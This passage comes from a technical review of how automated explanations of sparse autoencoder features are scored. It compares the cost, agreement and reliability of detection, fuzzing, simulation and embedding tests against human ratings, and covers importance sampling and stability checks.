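Testing only on hard negatives creates the opposite problem, because an explanation can lose most of its score over a distinction that seldom matters. *SAEBench* gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on 95% of tokens that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%, which other features have absorbed. The explanation "tokens that start with S" then has perfect recall and a precision of 0.95, which is excellent for most purposes.

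Now suppose the test has 100 activating tokens and 100 of the absorbed ones. The scorer accepts all 200 and gets 50%. The broad "stop" explanation, with a precision of 0.2, also got 50% on its hard negatives. The score no longer distinguishes an explanation that is wrong one time in 20 from one that is wrong four times in five.

In the S example, a better explainer wouldn't raise the score either, because the missing 5% follows no pattern that a short description could express. The low score reflects a defect in the feature, so it is useful for comparing SAEs but misleading as a measure of the explanation's quality.

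Reporting accuracy separately for random and hard negatives can avoid some of this confusion. Combining the two accuracies into one number requires knowing how common each kind of negative is in ordinary text.

### Choosing passages and correcting for the choice

Importance sampling does this in a principled way. The test deliberately overrepresents informative passages, then gives each one a weight that undoes the choice.

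Suppose that 500 of 100,000 passages contain "stop", and that 100 of those 500 activate the feature. A random sample of 200 passages would contain one "stop" passage on average. An evaluator could instead draw 100 passages from the 500 and 100 from the remaining 99,500, then weight each passage in the first group by 5 and each in the second by 995. About 20 of the 100 "stop" passages would activate the feature, and the scorer would accept all 100. After weighting, these count as 100 correct acceptances and 400 false ones. The 200 passages are therefore enough to estimate the broad explanation's precision at 0.2 and its correlation at 0.45, as in ordinary text. The same procedure would give a high score to the explanation for tokens that start with S.

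Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, developed a more general version for image neurons, where the costly step is paying people to say whether each image contains the concept. They estimate that labeling a whole dataset for one neuron and one explanation, with three raters per image, costs about $600.

Let āᵢ be a neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ the label, both standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the average of āᵢc̄ᵢ over all images. If the test draws image i with probability qᵢ, and uniform sampling would draw it with probability pᵢ, the estimate from a sample of n images is

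r ≈ (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) āᵢc̄ᵢ

The estimate is least noisy when qᵢ is proportional to |āᵢc̄ᵢ|, so that images that contribute more to the correlation are sampled more often. The activations are known in advance, but the test has to collect the labels. The researchers therefore used the image model SigLIP to guess the labels, and added a small constant so that every image could be selected. The mean and standard deviation of the labels also have to be estimated from the weighted sample.

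If SigLIP's predictions are poor, the estimate becomes noisier, but the weights still correct for the selection. Sampling by activation alone did much better than uniform sampling, though not as well as sampling by both activation and SigLIP's predictions. The same approach could work for text with a language model as the scorer, and the paper mentions compute-heavy simulation as a case where a guide that needs little compute would help.

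Weighting the passages magnifies the scorer's mistakes. In the earlier example of 200 text passages, if the scorer has the correct explanation but wrongly accepts one of the 100 passages without "stop", that mistake counts as 995 false acceptances, and the estimated correlation drops from 1 to 0.30. Anthropic had this problem when it weighted its snippets in 2023.

In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, human raters gave the wrong label 13% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters would still wrongly find the concept in 4.6% of the images without it. For a concept present in 1% of images, false positives would outnumber true positives by almost five to one.

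The researchers addressed this with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, three yes votes give a probability of 0.75. Two yes votes and one no vote give only 0.06, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Using Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five, in addition to the reduction from importance sampling. Together, the two methods reduce the cost per explanation from $600 to about $4.

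A second version of the method uses SigLIP's prediction for each image as the prior. This improves accuracy when SigLIP is reliable, but it also lets SigLIP influence the answer, which doesn't happen when SigLIP is used only to select images.

The version published at the computer vision conference CVPR, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), calls the sampling method Model-Guided Importance Sampling. In its tests, even the best explanation method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two recent methods based on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too specific. A study that shows raters only the most activating images, as earlier tests did, would not reveal this problem.

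### Generated text and the choice of corpus

Some tests generate their positive examples from the explanation and take their negatives from an existing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some negatives can be mislabeled, because the dataset can also contain the concept. For example, a model might write 50 passages with "stop" while the test treats 10,000 web passages as lacking it. At the frequency used earlier, about 50 of those web passages will contain "stop" and have the wrong label.

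Researchers who test this way tend to use statistics that barely change when labels are missing, such as the difference between the average activations on the two groups. Those statistics therefore fail the Missing Labels Test and do not show when an explanation is too narrow. Researchers can address this by having a model label every passage, including those from the dataset. They can also measure precision on generated text and recall on real text, then combine them into F1, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did.

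The corpus also affects which features get a score. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features over 10 million tokens from RedPajama, a collection of web text, in chunks of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the subject model's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%. Median scores hardly changed, going from 0.74 to 0.76 for detection and from 0.67 to 0.69 for embedding scoring. So an average score can look stable across corpora even though different features are left out in each.

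A unit that is active in both corpora may still respond to different patterns in each. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a neuron in the language model BERT could appear to have one clear meaning in the top examples from one dataset and a completely different meaning in those from another. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that looking only at the top examples contributed to this illusion. Testing an explanation on a second corpus, with weaker activations included, would address both possible causes.

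## Do the cheaper contrastive scores agree with simulation and with people?

Researchers often have hundreds of thousands of features to score, so cost largely determines which test they use. A cheaper test is a good substitute for simulation if it ranks explanations similarly, or if people agree with it where the rankings differ. Paulo and colleagues measured the costs of several tests and compared their scores with simulation scores and human ratings.

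### Where the savings come from

The table shows their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
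| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at about $50, because it needs only 4,000 input tokens per feature and a small model.

Detection uses fewer tokens than all-at-once simulation mainly because it puts five passages in each prompt. It needs 20 prompts of about 850 tokens each, of which roughly 600 are instructions and worked examples. Simulation needs 100 prompts of about 1,050 tokens each, because every passage has its own prompt. Its passages also use more tokens, since each token in a passage is given a separate line and a placeholder.

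Token-by-token simulation adds the cost of writing the answers. Its token counts, about 5,000 input and 470 output tokens per passage, seem too low for OpenAI's original token-by-token method, which would need 3,200 prompts for 100 passages of 32 tokens. They fit the later version that doesn't need token probabilities, in which the model writes out its predictions for a whole passage.

The dollar amounts reflect prices from around 2024. The costs in the Claude column correspond to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These rates also fit EleutherAI's earlier estimate, which used prices from July 30, 2024.

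All-at-once simulation costs about six times as much as detection with either Llama or Claude. This ratio should stay about the same if prices change, because both methods use almost entirely input tokens and the price per token cancels out. Token-by-token simulation costs 32 times as much as detection with Llama and 40 times as much with Claude, whose output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. Discounts for repeated text would lower both ratios. If the repeated instructions were free, the ratios with Llama would fall to about 3 for all-at-once simulation and 17 for token-by-token simulation.

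Simulation is also slower. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests on a single graphics card, scoring five passages took about 4 seconds with detection or fuzzing and 74 seconds with simulation. Part of the difference came from the software that forced the simulator's answers into a valid format.

Paulo and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between detection or fuzzing with Llama and simulation with Claude, because only simulation benefits from the more capable model. Token-by-token simulation with Claude costs about 370 times as much as detection with Llama, but Claude raised the median simulation score only from 0.29 to 0.33, so most of the extra cost goes toward a small improvement.

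The extra tokens in simulation come from prompting a general-purpose model, and a simulator trained for the task can avoid them. Transluce's simulator reads only an explanation and a passage, so with a 30-token explanation and 32-token passages it would read about 6,200 tokens per feature. That is fewer than detection needs, although someone first has to train it.

### Agreement with simulation

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9b. Llama 3.1 70b was the scorer for simulation, fuzzing and detection. These are the Spearman correlations between the scores:

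| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlations are all within 0.02 of these. With 800 explanations, the 95% interval is about 0.72 to 0.78 for fuzzing and 0.38 to 0.49 for detection, so we can be confident that fuzzing has the higher correlation for this SAE.

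Fuzzing and simulation still disagree often, despite a correlation of 0.75. If the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the two methods would rank two randomly chosen explanations in the same order about 78% of the time. Agreement with simulation would be 65% for detection, 59% for embedding and 55% for surprisal, compared with 50% by chance.

The order reflects how much each test depends on finding the right token. In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens, which is close to predicting where the activation is non-zero. In detection, the scorer only has to recognize the passage. Embedding and surprisal scoring also work on whole passages, without singling out the active token.

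A short calculation shows how little credit simulation gives for recognizing the passage. Suppose a feature is active on exactly one token in each of 100 passages and on none in another 100, with 32 tokens per passage. A simulator that knows which passages activate the feature, but not where, might predict the same value for every token of an activating passage. It would be perfect at detection, yet its simulation score would be only 0.13. If k tokens were active in each activating passage, always at the same strength, the score would be

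r = √(k / (64 − k))

which gives 0.38 for eight active tokens. Detection should therefore agree better with simulation on features that are active over long stretches of text.

Chen's independent measurements support this explanation. He split the simulation scores of 49 GPT-2 small features into the part that came from ranking tokens within passages and the part that came from telling passages apart. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing text. Of its average score of 0.331, 0.285 came from ranking tokens within passages and only 0.045 from telling passages apart.

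On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, by contrast, GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average, while Chen found that predicting each passage's true average activation at every token would score 0.288. Telling passages apart matters more on the neurons' test sets, so the correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation may not apply to neurons.

Detection scores also add little information about simulation scores once the fuzzing score is known. The correlations in the table give a partial correlation of about −0.24 between detection and simulation, holding fuzzing constant. Among explanations with equal fuzzing scores, those with higher detection scores therefore tend to do slightly worse on simulation. They may do well on detection more by describing the subject of the text than by identifying the token.

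In 2024, EleutherAI reported that the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation on GPT-2 features. This is consistent with the later Pearson correlations, which imply 0.64 for the same average if the two scores vary by similar amounts. But the average does not show how much of the agreement came from fuzzing, so the 2024 result is less favorable to detection than it looks.

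Fuzzing and detection scores have agreed less consistently. In 2024, EleutherAI found no correlation between them when the explainer had read randomly sampled activating passages, whereas the later study found a correlation of 0.73. The scorer in the 2024 study was failing on wrongly marked passages, which would have made the fuzzing scores a poor basis for comparison.

### A better simulator

Some of the disagreement could come from Llama's mistakes as a simulator. To check this, Paulo and colleagues repeated the simulations for 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

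| Correlation with simulation | Llama as simulator | Claude as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Every correlation rose by 0.06 to 0.08, and their order stayed the same. The starting values are lower than in the full study because this set is different and smaller. Paulo and colleagues expect that Claude would also have raised the correlations on the 800 explanations.

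All four correlations rose by similar amounts. If Claude had only removed random errors from the simulation scores, the correlations should have been multiplied by about the same factor, and the smallest would have barely changed. But 100 features are too few to conclude much from this difference. More importantly, detection's correlation remained far below fuzzing's, so a weak simulator does not explain most of the gap.

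### Comparing features or comparing explanations

All these correlations are across explanations of different features. Some features are easy to describe, so their explanations score well on any test. This raises the correlations even if the tests disagree about which of two explanations of the same feature is better. Choosing between explainers depends on agreement about explanations of the same feature.

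Two of the features discussed earlier give a little evidence. The broader explanation of the "buffer" feature and the more specific explanation of the food feature each scored higher than the alternative on both detection and fuzzing. The fuzzing scores were 0.95 to 0.80 for "buffer" and 0.89 to 0.57 for food. In both cases the explanations differed greatly in quality, and smaller differences would be a harder test.

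Paulo and colleagues also compared median scores for explanations from different sources, including explanations of 100 features written by a person:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

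The smallest model ranks last on all four tests. Only simulation scores the human explanations clearly higher than those from the two larger models. This may be because the person described more precisely which tokens were active, which raises simulation scores but has little effect on detection scores. Because the tests disagree, fuzzing or detection alone is not enough to show that a model explains features as well as people do.

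### Agreement with people

People have to judge the scores too, because agreement with simulation only shows that a cheap test shares simulation's strengths and weaknesses. Paulo and colleagues asked human raters how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. There were 700 passages in total, at least five for each explanation. The raters used a four-point scale:

1. The explanation is not related to the text.
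2. It is vaguely related to the text.
3. It is incomplete, but present in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each explanation and correlated the averages with the automated scores. The intervals below are approximate and come from the standard formula for a correlation across 81 items.

| Test | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Rough 95% interval |
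|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

Fuzzing has the highest correlation, but the data do not establish that it is better than simulation or detection. All the correlations come from the same 81 explanations, so checking whether their intervals overlap is not enough, and a suitable test also needs the correlations between the scores. Using those from the 800-explanation study gives p-values of about 0.12 for fuzzing against simulation and 0.10 for fuzzing against detection. Confirming a difference as small as 0.09 would probably take around 250 explanations. The same test does show that surprisal and embedding are worse than the other three.

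Detection has a correlation of only 0.44 with simulation, but it matches people about as well as simulation does. This is a good reason not to treat simulation as the standard for tests that use less compute. EleutherAI likewise describes its comparison with simulation as a sanity check and not a comparison with the truth.

### Does the rating question favor fuzzing?

The rating scale probably gives fuzzing an advantage. Its highest rating is for an explanation that describes the activation of the tokens, so raters have to consider which tokens are active. Judging whether an explanation fits those tokens is almost the same task as judging a correctly marked passage in fuzzing. In detection, the scorer sees passages without marks.

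But simulation also depends on individual tokens, so if the question strongly favored every token-level test, simulation should have beaten detection. It did no better, though its scores may have been too noisy to benefit, given that Llama was a weaker simulator than Claude. The results are compatible with a modest bias toward fuzzing but cannot show how large it is.

The scale also shares a limitation with Anthropic's rubric, because its top rating only makes sense for text on which the feature is active. High agreement with these ratings is therefore evidence that a score measures recall, but little evidence of whether it measures precision.

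Paulo and Belrose's intruder test avoids the rating scale, and human accuracy on it also matched fuzzing scores better than detection scores. The same kind of significance test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that gap, which is stronger evidence for fuzzing, but the intruder test also marks the tokens. Researchers could check whether fuzzing still matches human judgment better when people predict which unmarked passages activate a feature.

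Human judgments contain errors, which limit how strongly any score can correlate with them. On 40 features in the intruder study, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, even though each feature had only three to five trials. Claude's scores correlated with those of the same two people at 0.86 and 0.69. A single rater is therefore an unreliable standard, and a correlation of 0.69 with human scores may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

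### Four disagreements

Paulo and colleagues examined four explanations, chosen because they scored well on one test and badly on another. These cases show how the tests can differ, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The earlier "linking verbs" explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, and the detection score was the better guide to its quality. In fuzzing, the scorer correctly accepted "is" as the active token in "this is technically correct syntax". In detection, where no tokens are marked, it rejected that passage and accepted others on which the feature was inactive, including one that contains "is". The detection score is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the explanation did not help the scorer find text that activates the feature.

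**URLs with query parameters** scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing was the better guide to whether the explanation had the right subject, but its score was too high because the scorer only had to accept marked links and reject marks on ordinary words. The simulator had to predict which parts of each URL were active, which the explanation didn't specify. Such an omission can greatly lower the simulation score. If the simulator marks every token of a URL and only one in 25 is active, its correlation is about √(1/25), or 0.2, even though it has found every activation. Simulation would be the better guide for someone who needs to know which part of the URL matters.

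The explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 with simulation and 0.43 with embedding, and simulation was clearly the better guide. The feature was active on "plus" in passages about installation costs, potato bread and an interview with a comics artist. The simulator picked out the word, but the embedding model compared the explanation with the passages' subjects, which had nothing to do with conjunctions. The explanation is still wordier than necessary. If these examples are typical, "the word 'plus', used to add something" might have done at least as well.

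The explanation about direction and movement scored 0.74 with embedding and 0.04 with simulation. Simulation was the better guide to the explanation as written, which covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. That list is so broad that it gives almost no help in locating the activation. In one passage, the simulator marked "waited" and the "to" in "to speak", but missed the real activation in "to close down". The embedding score is still a useful clue, since most of the activating sentences mention motion. Someone revising the explanation could keep that theme and look for a narrower description of the words.

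Simulation was more accurate in the last two cases, but its low score for the URL explanation could have led someone to discard a mostly correct description.

### Independent evidence

Paulo and colleagues designed the cheaper tests that they compared with simulation. Paulo and Belrose's later study comes from the same lab, and both worked on the earlier paper. This doesn't make the correlations wrong, but the developers chose the prompts, features and rating scale, and may have been better at tuning their own tests than simulation.

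Other researchers have relied on the result without repeating it. *SAEBench* bases its interpretability score on detection and cites Paulo and colleagues for the agreement between language models and people. Their correlation of 0.59 came from a different scorer and many more passages per feature, so it does not show how well *SAEBench*'s scores, which come from GPT-4o mini on 14 sequences, would match human ratings.

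*C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAE features split and overlap less, includes a small independent check in which three people repeated the automated explaining and judging process on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5 mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. With 30 features, the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

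The 97.3% match rate and the 0.74 correlation are compatible. Each person made about 15 predictions per feature, so a 97.3% match rate means less than one disagreement for every two features. If the score is the share of correct predictions, the correlation could be as low as 0.74 only if the features' scores were close together. The check shows that GPT-5 mini applies explanations much as people do. It doesn't compare the test with simulation or measure whether people consider the high-scoring explanations good.

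In 2026, Van der Ben and colleagues ran simulation, detection and fuzzing on the same SAEs, without EleutherAI's involvement. The tests did not consistently favor the same designs. In one comparison, simulation found a small-to-medium difference between two types of SAE, while fuzzing found almost none. The researchers judged detection the most stable of the tests and fuzzing unreliable under every condition they varied. Fuzzing agreed best with simulation and human ratings in EleutherAI's studies, but it may be the hardest of the tests to reproduce.

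## Are the scores stable enough to rank features or autoencoders?

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. Scoring explanations by their length would be perfectly reliable but have almost no validity. Agreement with human ratings is evidence of validity. In their 2026 preprint, van der Ben and colleagues studied only reliability, by changing details of the scoring pipeline and checking whether features kept the same scores.

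### The intraclass correlation

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between features' long-run average scores, and W is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if repeated scores of a feature are always identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than scores of different features. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 or more is good.

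The ICC depends on both how much the features differ and how noisy the test is. Suppose repeated scores of a feature have a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is 0.69 if the features' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, but 0.20 if the averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, even though the test is equally noisy in both cases.

### Scoring the same features again

The experiments used SAEs trained on one layer each of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each experiment, the researchers aimed for about 250 features. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, except in the comparison of explainers, wrote all the explanations. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

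- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, each from the 100 passages that activate the feature most strongly
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
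|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection are robust to paraphrasing, as they should be if the scorer responds to the meaning of an explanation. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made it more likely to treat them as equivalent. But the ICCs on Pythia were similar with paraphrases from GPT-4o mini, at 0.80 for simulation, 0.87 for detection and 0.33 for fuzzing. A fourth measure, purity, tests whether a feature's strongest activations all fit the explanation. It was about as unstable as simulation under new draws.

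The low ICCs for corpus are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to programming syntax may correctly get a different score on Wikipedia than on GitHub. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Even so, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than chance would predict.

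### What went wrong with the draws?

A new draw changes the explainer's examples and the test passages, but the explanation often stays nearly the same. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations were about algebraic equations and nearly identical. The feature's simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, and that comparing explanations for similarity cannot reveal it.

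Their table of averages suggests an additional cause. These are the mean simulation scores of all the features in each draw:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The average scores vary by about 0.6 between draws. Averages over this many features would typically vary by only about 0.02 if each feature's passages were chosen independently at random. The five draws also rank in the same order for two unrelated sets of features, so something common to every feature in a draw must be affecting the scores. Perhaps the code used the same random seed for every feature, which put the passages in the same order, and that order affected the scores.

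The ICC used for draws counts such a shift as disagreement between a feature's own scores. Based on the published means and standard deviations, subtracting each draw's average would raise simulation's ICC to roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still poor, so these simulation scores cannot be used to rank features even without the shift.

It is less clear how far the result applies to simulation as OpenAI designed it. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. If the code used that prompt, each score would be a correlation over a small number of passages instead of hundreds of tokens. With 20 passages, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17.

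The detection scores also look too low. One Pythia feature, whose explanation was particular species of bacteria in the context of infection, had a simulation score of 0.87 on the Pile but a detection score of only 0.60. Strongly activating passages about bacteria should be easy to tell from random text, which suggests something other than the quality of the explanations lowered the detection scores.

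### Steady averages and changing rankings

Average scores were fairly stable, apart from simulation and purity under new draws. Across the four corpora, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. But the ranking of features can change even when the average doesn't. If three features score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one run and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 on the next, the average is 0.7 both times, but a different feature comes first. With 250 features, independent errors of 0.1 in each score change the average by only about 0.006.

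To measure this reshuffling, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each run. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided that ratio by the value expected from random lists. They call the result the lift. A lift of 1 means that the lists overlap no more than expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from the 239 features in Pythia's draw experiment would share 0.4 features on average.

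Under new draws, simulation had a lift of 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, detection had 2.1 and 1.0, and fuzzing had 6.2 and 4.5. Even on Pythia, where fuzzing's lift was higher, its lists shared only about two of their ten features. When only the wording changed, detection's lists on Pythia shared about nine of ten features.

The list of top-scoring features can change almost completely even when the ICC is good. When the explainer changed, detection's ICC on Pythia was 0.75, but the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. With ten activating and ten non-activating passages, yes-or-no answers produce scores in steps of 0.05, and the scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Many features must therefore have been tied or separated by one answer, so the top ten depended largely on chance. For someone choosing features to study or to use for steering a model, this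 matters more than a small error in the average.

### Would more passages help?

More passages would probably cure much of the instability between draws. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test made m times longer:

new ICC = m · ICC / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC)

With m = 10, a detection test would have about 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, the numbers that Paulo and colleagues used.

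| | ICC with the original test | Predicted ICC with ten times the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.16 | 0.66 |

The formula assumes that the extra passages have independent errors, so its predictions are optimistic if some of the noise comes from the explanation. Reducing that noise would require giving the explainer more or better examples. More passages also wouldn't remove the effects of the corpus, the explainer or the scorer, such as a scorer's consistent misreading of a certain phrase.

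Longer tests also require more text. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 320,000 tokens in each corpus, split into 10,000 sequences of 32. On Apertus, 264 features were active at least once in some corpus, but only 130 had ten activating passages. Collecting 100 passages per feature would take a far larger sample, such as Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens, and the rarest features would still have too few.

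### Fuzzing and the human ratings

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, yet in EleutherAI's study fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.69. An unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything. If the errors in the scores and the ratings are independent, the correlation between them is at most

√(reliability of the scores × reliability of the ratings)

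Even if the human ratings were perfect, fuzzing would need a reliability of at least 0.69², or 0.48, to correlate with them at 0.69. Unless the 0.69 is an overestimate, fuzzing must have been more reliable in EleutherAI's study than under new draws in the later one. This is consistent with the prediction for a longer test.

The two studies' fuzzing tests also performed very differently. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76, while van der Ben and colleagues' averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. When a test barely separates right from wrong marks, its scores are little more than noise, and a paraphrase can easily reorder them. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same prompt instructions as EleutherAI, but a different scorer and far fewer passages per feature. The low averages show that this version of fuzzing failed at its task, so they are weak evidence about versions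 that work.

Fuzzing was also the most stable of the three tests under new draws, the change van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking by default. It did worst when the explainer or the wording changed, but the uncertainty there is large. For a change of explainer on Pythia, the 95% interval for fuzzing's ICC runs from −0.13 to 0.65. The evidence supports checking fuzzing's reliability in each new setup, but not ruling it out.

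### Can average scores rank autoencoders?

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. They compared three SAE designs: a standard SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the design of the SAE for 2%. The design had its largest share, 15%, in detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table.)

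These percentages add up to about 100 but don't include differences between features, so they are probably shares of the variation from these five sources rather than of all the variation in scores. The estimate for design is also imprecise because it rests on only three SAEs per model.

Pipeline choices can change average scores almost as much as SAE design does. On Pythia, the largest gap between designs was in simulation, where the standard SAE averaged 0.76 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.60. Switching the corpus from the Pile to GitHub code lowered the BatchTopK SAE's average from 0.71 to 0.57. Comparing one paper's score for a standard SAE on code with another's for a Matryoshka SAE on the Pile could therefore hide most of the gap between the designs.

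A comparison within one study is safer, because both SAEs go through the same pipeline and errors in individual scores average out. With 250 features from each SAE, the gap of 0.15 between the standard and Matryoshka designs is about five times its standard error. Comparing averages can therefore still be informative when draws account for a large share of the variance, even if the individual features cannot be ranked.

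The standard error doesn't account for other problems, such as differences in which features each SAE contributes. On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 in detection, compared with 0.62 for each of the other designs. In the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 with the same explainer and corpus, probably because the two experiments used different selections of features. That drop is as large as BatchTopK's apparent advantage over the other designs.

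The ranking can also depend on the test. In detection on Pythia, Matryoshka scored slightly above the standard SAE. Anthropic could not rank the newer designs with its contrastive tests either. Average scores from one fixed pipeline can reveal large differences between SAEs, but detecting small ones requires repeated draws, matched rules for selecting features and more than one kind of test.

### A stability check and a checklist

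Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before interpreting its scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary, by default the random draw.
2. Score the same features several times, changing only that factor.
3. Compute the ICC, and treat the scores as unreliable if it is below 0.5.
4. Compute the lift for the highest-scoring features, and distrust the selection if it is below 2.

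The check is affordable because it needs only a sample of features. At the Llama prices that Paulo and colleagues used, five detection runs on 250 features, with 100 passages each, would cost about $7. The check should also compare the runs' averages, because a shift like the one in the simulation scores points to a fault that more passages would not fix.

Under the accompanying checklist, papers should report the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. They should also report two things the checklist omits: the scorer, since earlier work had already shown that changing it can change the scores, and the non-activating passages, since these determine how well a test detects broad explanations.

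The preprint has the same gap. Van der Ben and colleagues used only Gemini Flash as the scorer and tested one layer in each model, so their results don't show how much the choice of scorer or layer matters. They acknowledge these limits and don't claim that their findings generalize to other scorers, layers or designs.

### Do the scores separate trained networks from random ones?

A perfectly repeatable score could still be high for features that have nothing to do with what a model learned. Researchers have tested for this by replacing some part of the process with random values. Their results seem to conflict because they replaced different parts.

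| What is random | What is still trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | The language model and SAE | Median of 0.51 in fuzzing and detection |
| The whole SAE | The language model | Median of 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection |
| Part of the SAE | The language model and the rest of the SAE | 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE |
| The language model's weights | The SAE | Often close to the scores for a trained model |
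| The vector for each input token, redrawn every time | The language model's other weights and the SAE | Near chance |

Paulo and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows. Scoring random explanations only checks that the scorer is using the explanation, while scoring an SAE with random weights shows whether SAE training matters. The random-weight SAE's features scored little better than random explanations and far below the trained SAE's medians of about 0.75, so by this test the scores easily distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one.

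An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reached a similar conclusion using simulation. Its SAE features outscored the baselines, especially in early layers, even when the test used only random passages, though scores were much lower on those passages. The random-passage test probably understated the SAE features' advantage because they were active less often than the baselines.

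### Random parts inside an autoencoder

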